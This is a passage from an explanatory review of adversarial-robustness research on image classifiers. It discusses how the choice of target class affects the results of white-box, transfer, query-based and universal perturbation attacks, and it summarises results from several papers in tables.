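| Further reduction with MALT | 0 to 0.07 points | 0.02 to 0.06 points |
| Additional images fooled | 0 to 7 of 10,000 | 1 to 3 of 5,000 |
| Speed relative to AutoAttack | 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast | 4.9 to 5.2 times as fast |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. On CIFAR-100, APGD's random starting points can also change the result slightly between runs, so Melamed and colleagues counted an extra success only if its target class was outside the nine that AutoAttack tries.

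The speed-up comes from leaving out all of AutoAttack's attacks except targeted APGD, not from ranking the targets better. MALT needs up to 1,900 passes per image and AutoAttack 9,727, of which targeted APGD accounts for only 1,800. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD alone came within 0.1 percentage points of the full AutoAttack result on both CIFAR-100 networks and both ImageNet networks. A tester could therefore run only targeted APGD to get most of the speed-up and still choose targets by score.

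Leaving out the other attacks is risky when testing unusual defences. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD left a robust accuracy of 32.34%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine leading networks, and those results don't show how it would do on a defence like that.

Robust accuracy on one of the ImageNet networks was 59.84% whether MALT ranked 100 wrong classes or all 999. MALT still attacked only nine of the 999, so attacking the other 990 might reveal further errors. Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results suggest that it would reveal few, since attacking five targets came within 0.2% of the result for attacking all 99.

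### Target choice in current tests

Choosing targets by score is still common. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard for robustness tests, and RobustBench bases its ranking on AutoAttack. The targeted attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* also use the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence, and FastJSMA (2025) tries the highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

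*Adversarial Frontiers* also provides evidence on when targets are worth the computation. Based on 17 networks, it builds combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding the run that improves the result most per pass. Each run can be untargeted, targeted or an untargeted restart from a random point. The procedure divided a total of 12,000 passes per image as follows.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
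| First untargeted runs | 1,800 | 2,700 | 3,300 | 3,200 |
| Random restarts | 5,000 | 9,300 | 4,000 | 8,700 |
| Targeted runs | 5,200 | 0 | 4,700 | 100 |

Targets were therefore useful for L0 and L2 but added almost nothing for L∞, the measure that Gowal and colleagues used. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *Adversarial Frontiers* looked for the smallest change that causes an error and averaged over a wide range of sizes, while Gowal and colleagues looked for any error within one limit.

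At the usual L∞ limit, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the new combination on 8 of 13 networks that the procedure hadn't used, though the average difference was only 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack's greater use of targets may have contributed, but the paper doesn't test this separately.

For L2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the usual limit, even with only 4,000 passes and no targeted runs. Better search methods were enough to lower the reported robustness without a change in the choice of targets.

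*Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't compare ways of ranking targets, so MALT's results remain the most direct evidence on leading networks. In those results, the gain from better ranking was less than 0.1 percentage points. It is unclear whether the gain is larger on networks released since then.

### When the choice of targets overstates robustness

The choice among high-scoring targets makes little difference, but replacing them with random or least-likely targets can change the result completely. A network can withstand attacks aimed at most classes and still have one wrong class close to almost every image. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack on ImageNet, the network would have appeared 98% robust in a test with random targets, although the same attack could cause an error on every image.

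Gowal and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of target classes affected the comparison between two defences. The developers had trained a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-152, and a variant with extra "denoise" blocks against attacks with random targets and an L∞ limit of 16/255. In their tests, which also used random targets, the denoising network had been more robust.

On the first 1,000 test images, Gowal and colleagues found that the denoising network also looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but that the two networks were about equally robust under MultiTargeted with the same number of steps. They suggest that attacks on the denoising network can reach fewer wrong classes. A random target is then less likely to be reachable, and untargeted PGD is more likely to move towards a class that it can't reach. The denoising blocks may have made many wrong classes harder to reach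 without making misclassification any harder to cause.

Least-likely targets are even less suitable than random ones for estimating resistance to any error, because they usually need a larger change. They also don't guarantee an upper limit on the difficulty of a targeted attack, since the lowest-scoring class isn't always the one that needs the largest change.

#### When only some errors do harm

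Counting any error as a failure is arguably the wrong standard. Few users would mind if an attack only made a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. If only a particular error does harm, a targeted test measures the relevant risk, and an untargeted one can make the system look weaker than it is in practice. Gowal and colleagues accept that their result for the denoising network does not necessarily contradict the earlier one, because the two tests measured different things.

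A robustness test should target the harmful classes rather than random ones. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is given a stop sign, and the dangerous errors are to read it as one of eight speed limits. Random targets would mostly measure how easily the sign is misclassified as something harmless, such as a roadworks warning. The least-likely class might be harmless too. The relevant distance is to the nearest of the eight dangerous classes, so the tester should target all eight and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This is equivalent to an untargeted test if every wrong class is harmful, and to an ordinary targeted test if only one is.

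The attack's loss may also have to change. MultiTargeted and MALT can compare the target with the correct class alone because any misclassification counts as a success. If the image has to be classified as a speed limit, the attack also has to keep the scores of the roadworks sign and all other harmless classes below the target's. The tester should then use the full margin, which compares the target with the highest-scoring other class, and count a success only if the final label is one of the dangerous ones.

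## How does the target class matter for unseen models and for perturbations shared by many images?

With full access to a network, Carlini and Wagner reached every target they tried, but an attacker under tighter constraints may fail to reach some targets. The attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a different network, may have only a limited number of queries, or may need a single perturbation that works on thousands of images.

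### Perturbations built on a surrogate model

A perturbation that makes a surrogate model output the target class can still fail on the victim, the network the attacker wants to fool. The victim may keep the original label or output a third class. Only the first outcome defeats an untargeted attack.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested targeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They built perturbations using four networks at once and submitted perturbed versions of 100 images that the service had originally labelled correctly. Their best attack removed the correct label for 51 images but produced the target label for only 18. The count of 18 is generous, because the service returns up to ten labels per image and a match with any of them counted.

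A separate experiment on 1,000 ImageNet-style images varied the target class's rank. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often the victim model output the target class for three versions of the attack, which differ only in their loss function.

| Target rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
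| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and minimising it raises the target's probability. The logit loss depends only on the target's logit, and minimising it raises that logit. Po+Trip, an older proposal, combines a distance to the target's label in a curved space with a term that pushes the image away from its original class.

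Success falls for all three attacks as the target class moves down the ranking. A random target ranks about 500th on average, so a test with random targets misses the hardest cases. Moving from the 500th class to the last one lowers success by another 18 percentage points for both cross-entropy and the logit loss. The choice of target also changes which attack looks strongest. Cross-entropy has the highest success rate on the second-ranked class but the lowest from the tenth class down.

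Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to the size of its derivatives. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is F_t − 1, where F_t is the target's probability. It shrinks toward zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target, while the derivative of the logit loss is always −1. Their size can't be the whole explanation, because the attack rescales the derivatives at every step and then uses only their signs. Smaller derivatives therefore produce steps of the same size, unless rounding turns them into zeros.

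The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target relative to its rivals, weighting each rival by its probability on the surrogate, but other classes may compete with the target on the victim. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss has the same weakness, since it depends on the surrogate's leading rival. Zhao and colleagues found that it did consistently worse than the logit loss. Focusing on the leading rival helps the attack on the surrogate but may hurt it on another network.

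#### How much depends on the surrogate

The choice of networks can matter more than the target's rank. The next table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for every combination of four networks, using the logit loss and 300 steps. Each image had the same assigned target in every combination, so the differences can't come from the choice of target.

| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-50 | Victim: DenseNet-121 | Victim: VGG-16 | Victim: Inception v3 |
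|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

The best combination succeeds about 80 times as often as the worst. With the same loss, the second-ranked class was only 1.6 times as easy to reach as the last-ranked class.

Running the attack for more steps can also improve targeted transfer. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 29.3% after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300. Earlier studies typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which made targeted transfer look harder than it is. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a further stage of optimisation, which fine-tunes the perturbations and averages along the way. This raised success with random targets from 11.3% to 50.3% between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but the same method reached only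 16.2% with Inception v3 as the victim.

It isn't clear what makes a good surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 do well because they have skip connections, which carry signals past some layers. But *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that AlexNet, a simple early network without skip connections, was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.39 between the success rates of targeted and untargeted transferred attacks, so a surrogate that works well for causing any error may not be the best for reaching a chosen class.

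### When the two models share no classes

An attacker may not have a surrogate model trained on the target class. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this case with 30 groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds or big cats. They trained the surrogates on 15 of the groups and the victim models on the other 15.

The attacker first runs ordinary images from the surrogate's classes through the victim model and records its labels. If the victim labels many lizards "snake", the attacker can use lizard as a proxy for snake. The attacker then builds a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify an image as a lizard, and hopes the victim will output "snake". The more successful of the paper's two attacks adjusts the features in the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final output.

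The same target could be easy or nearly impossible to reach, depending on the stand-in class. The success rates below are averages over six victim models.

| Target class | Stand-in class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |
| Beetle | Insect | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% |
| Crab | Turtle | 25.1% |
| Crab | Fish | 25.0% |

If the researchers had tried only boats, a low success rate for large vehicles would therefore have been misleading. The victim's labels for ordinary images also don't fully predict which stand-in will work. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the eleven pairs with the strongest correspondence in this experiment, and four succeeded less than 25% of the time.

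Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the target class. The surrogates classified images into ImageNet's classes and the victims classified scenes, but eight of the tested targets were in both sets of classes, so the attack could aim at the target itself instead of a substitute. The success rate still ranged from 20.9% for barn to 80.8% for shoe shop. Even the images aimed at barn lost their original label 85.1% of the time, so the difference lay in which class the victims assigned instead. Some targets may be intrinsically harder, but images of the same kind of place may also differ between the two datasets.

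#### The image's original class

The starting image mattered almost as much. When Inkawhich and colleagues used the lizard class to reach the snake class, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. When they used the insect class to reach the beetle class, success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi.

No source class was best for both targets, so an attacker can't just look for images that are vulnerable in general. The figures are averages over six victim networks, so a quirk of one network probably doesn't explain this result. However, the paper shows this breakdown for only two pairs of target and stand-in. All the perturbations also came from the same two surrogates, and others might produce a different order.

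### Choosing a target while querying the model

An attacker who can submit many images and read the class probabilities does not need a surrogate model. Many such attacks are untargeted and try only to lower the probability of the correct class, which can waste queries. If the correct class falls from 60% to 40% and the lost 20 points spread over hundreds of classes, it probably still leads, but if they all go to a class that started at 25%, that class leads with 45%.

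Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, describe the unfocused search as "class drift" and propose a simple remedy:

1. Run the untargeted attack for a few steps.
2. Find the wrong class that now has the highest probability.
3. Try to raise that class for the rest of the attack, and stop as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label.

The attack never changes its target after step 2. The timing of the switch made no detectable difference anywhere between 5 and 500 steps.

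They tried this with three attacks on five standard ImageNet networks, using 100 images per network, an L∞ limit of 8/255 and usually up to 10,000 steps. SimBA tests small preset patterns one at a time and keeps those that help. Square Attack changes random square patches. Bandits uses its queries to estimate derivatives. For comparison, they also ran each attack with the class where the untargeted attack had eventually ended as the target, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance.

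| | Untargeted | Opportunistic target | Final class known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| SimBA, ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| Square Attack, ResNet-50 | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits, ResNet-50 | 25% | 24% | 25% |

Square Attack already succeeded on every image for the other four networks, so its success rate could not improve there. Tariolle and Yger also compared the average number of steps across all five networks, counting each failure as 10,000 steps. The opportunistic target reduced this average by 29.5% for Square Attack, from 1,076 to 759, but by only 4.8% for SimBA. Bandits became slightly slower, and Tariolle and Yger suggest this is because its estimated derivatives already give it a direction.

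Sticking to one target class helps only if it is a good one. With a random target on ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate dropped to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, well below the untargeted results. Targeting the wrong class that scored highest on the unaltered image worked almost as well as using the opportunistic target, with SimBA succeeding on 79% and 80% of images respectively. The top-scoring wrong class is therefore a good enough target for this purpose, though it may not be the nearest class.

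#### Is a fixed target necessary?

Square Attack normally uses the margin, which compares the correct class with whichever other class currently scores highest. Tariolle and Yger replaced the margin with cross-entropy to see what a fixed target would add. In a longer test on ResNet-50, the attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 85.0% of images, and adding an opportunistic target raised this to 98.0%. With the margin, it succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without the opportunistic target. The opportunistic target is thus mainly a substitute for the margin.

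The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the common denominator cancels. An attacker who sees the probabilities, as SimBA requires, can therefore compute the margin without seeing the logits. This weakens the argument that a fixed target remains useful when the logits are hidden. A fixed target would have a clearer advantage if the classifier revealed only the order of the classes, but the experiments didn't test that case.

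#### No gain on adversarially trained networks

On two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, there was no statistically significant difference between the untargeted, opportunistic and known-target versions of SimBA or Square Attack. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images, and Square Attack on 56% to 70%.

Tariolle and Yger attribute this to how difficulty varies between images. On the standard ResNet-50, many images took between 100 and 5,000 steps, which left time for a better direction to help. On its adversarially trained counterpart, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or was still failing at the step limit for all but nine or ten images. In one comparison, the three versions failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, nearly the same ones each time.

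The explanation fits the data, but 50 images are too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points. An image may also still have an adversarial example that 10,000 steps of random search didn't find. Gowal and colleagues found errors on such networks by trying one class after another with full access to the model. An opportunistic attack can't try a second class if the first turns out to be unreachable.

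#### Queries for an attacker with a fixed target

Querying the victim can also make up for a poor match between it and the surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues used their transferred perturbations as starting points for an attack that estimates the victim's derivatives through queries. For four combinations of target and stand-in class, the transferred perturbations alone succeeded between 24% and 57% of the time, but after 1,000 queries success was near or above 80% for all four. For the hardest target, animals of the weasel family, the query attack without a transferred starting point reached only 30% after the same number of queries. Much of the original difference between these targets therefore came from how well the perturbations transferred rather than from a fixed limit on reaching the class.

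### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Because it can't be tailored to a particular image, the same pattern has to raise the target class's score above those of many different source classes.

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) builds a targeted universal perturbation by going through a large set of images. If an image with the current perturbation doesn't get the target label, the method takes one targeted step on that image. If the image then gets the target label, the method adds the step to the perturbation and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit.

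The patterns were built from 40,000 ImageNet images and tested on 10,000 others. The table shows success on the test images when the pattern's L2 norm is limited to 6% or 8% of an average image's.

| Target class | VGG-16, 6% | VGG-19, 6% | ResNet-50, 6% | VGG-16, 8% | VGG-19, 8% | ResNet-50, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 55.2% | 66.5% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 48.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 91.3% |
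| Broccoli | 29.0% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 73.9% |

Broccoli was the hardest target on every network and at both sizes. Hirano and Takemoto built each pattern on the network they tested, so a mismatched surrogate can't explain this. The patterns had almost the same success on the images used to build them, so overfitting to those images doesn't explain it either. This is fairly good evidence of a difference between classes, although the search, which made at most five passes through the images, may also have been less effective for broccoli.

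The order of the other two classes depends on the network. Golf ball was easier than stone wall on both VGG networks but harder on ResNet-50. Only three of the 1,000 classes were tested, so the results can't show how wide the full range is or what makes a class easy.

Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to build one pattern for each of the 1,000 classes, starting from a plain grey image and using no photographs, but they report only averages. The average success rate was 65.9% on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50, 21.8% on DenseNet-121 and 4.7% on Inception v3. VGG-16 was much easier to fool than ResNet-50, whereas Hirano and Takemoto found ResNet-50 easier for all three of their classes. The two teams used different methods and measures of perturbation size, so their results don't establish which network is generally more vulnerable.

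Both teams noticed that their patterns contained recognisable traces of the target, such as the outline of an object. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reaching the same class on different networks requires features that those networks share. A much simpler change can cause errors on many images if any wrong class will do. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) use a filter of only nine numbers, which changes each pixel according to its own value and those of its eight neighbours. They optimised the filter to raise the loss for the original label, without a target, and it fooled different ImageNet networks 30% to 80% of the time. The filter mostly alters existing edges. They also give a formula for aiming it at a chosen class, but nine numbers can encode little of an object's shape.

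#### A universal perturbation built from words

The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* works without access to the victim model or its training images. It uses CLIP, a public model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The attacker adds a pattern to public images and measures how this shifts CLIP's internal representation of them. An optimiser then adjusts the pattern until the shift points towards the name of the target class and away from the names of the other classes.

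The paper describes the attack as robust to the choice of target, based on five CIFAR-10 classes. Averaged over seven network designs, success ranged from 90.1% for dog to 98.5% for truck. This range varied considerably with the network attacked. On VGG networks, success was 80.9% for horse and 97.5% for truck, while on vision transformers it was between 96.1% and 98.9% for all five classes. The patterns were also large, with an L∞ limit of 32/255, twice the limit in Zhao and colleagues' tests. High success rates leave little room for differences between classes. In Hirano and Takemoto's results, the gap between golf ball and broccoli also narrowed on all three networks when the limit increased.

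The much larger gap between bicycle and road on CIFAR-100, mentioned earlier, shows that this robustness doesn't extend to every class. Roads may not be inherently hard to imitate, because the attack's success also depends on how CLIP represents the word and which public images the attacker uses. Even for a single class, changing the surrogate can change the success rate a lot. When the target was hen, the attack succeeded against a vision transformer on 63.4% of ImageNet images with CLIP as the surrogate, but on only 14.7% with SigLIP, a similar model of images and text.

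Classes that resemble the target can also make a targeted attack less successful. Across seven ImageNet network designs, the target class "hen" was the top label for 69.7% of altered images on average, but among the top five for 95.5%. The paper attributes the gap to ImageNet's many similar classes, such as rooster and partridge. When the researchers stopped pushing the pattern away from the names of other classes, success on ResNet networks fell from 77.6% to 20.4%.

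This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that an attack transfers best when it ignores the rival classes. The surrogate models may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' surrogates were trained to separate the same 1,000 classes as the victim models, so a higher logit for "hen" already reflected features that distinguish hens from partridges. CLIP wasn't trained on that list of classes, so a change to an image can make it match both "hen" and "partridge" better.
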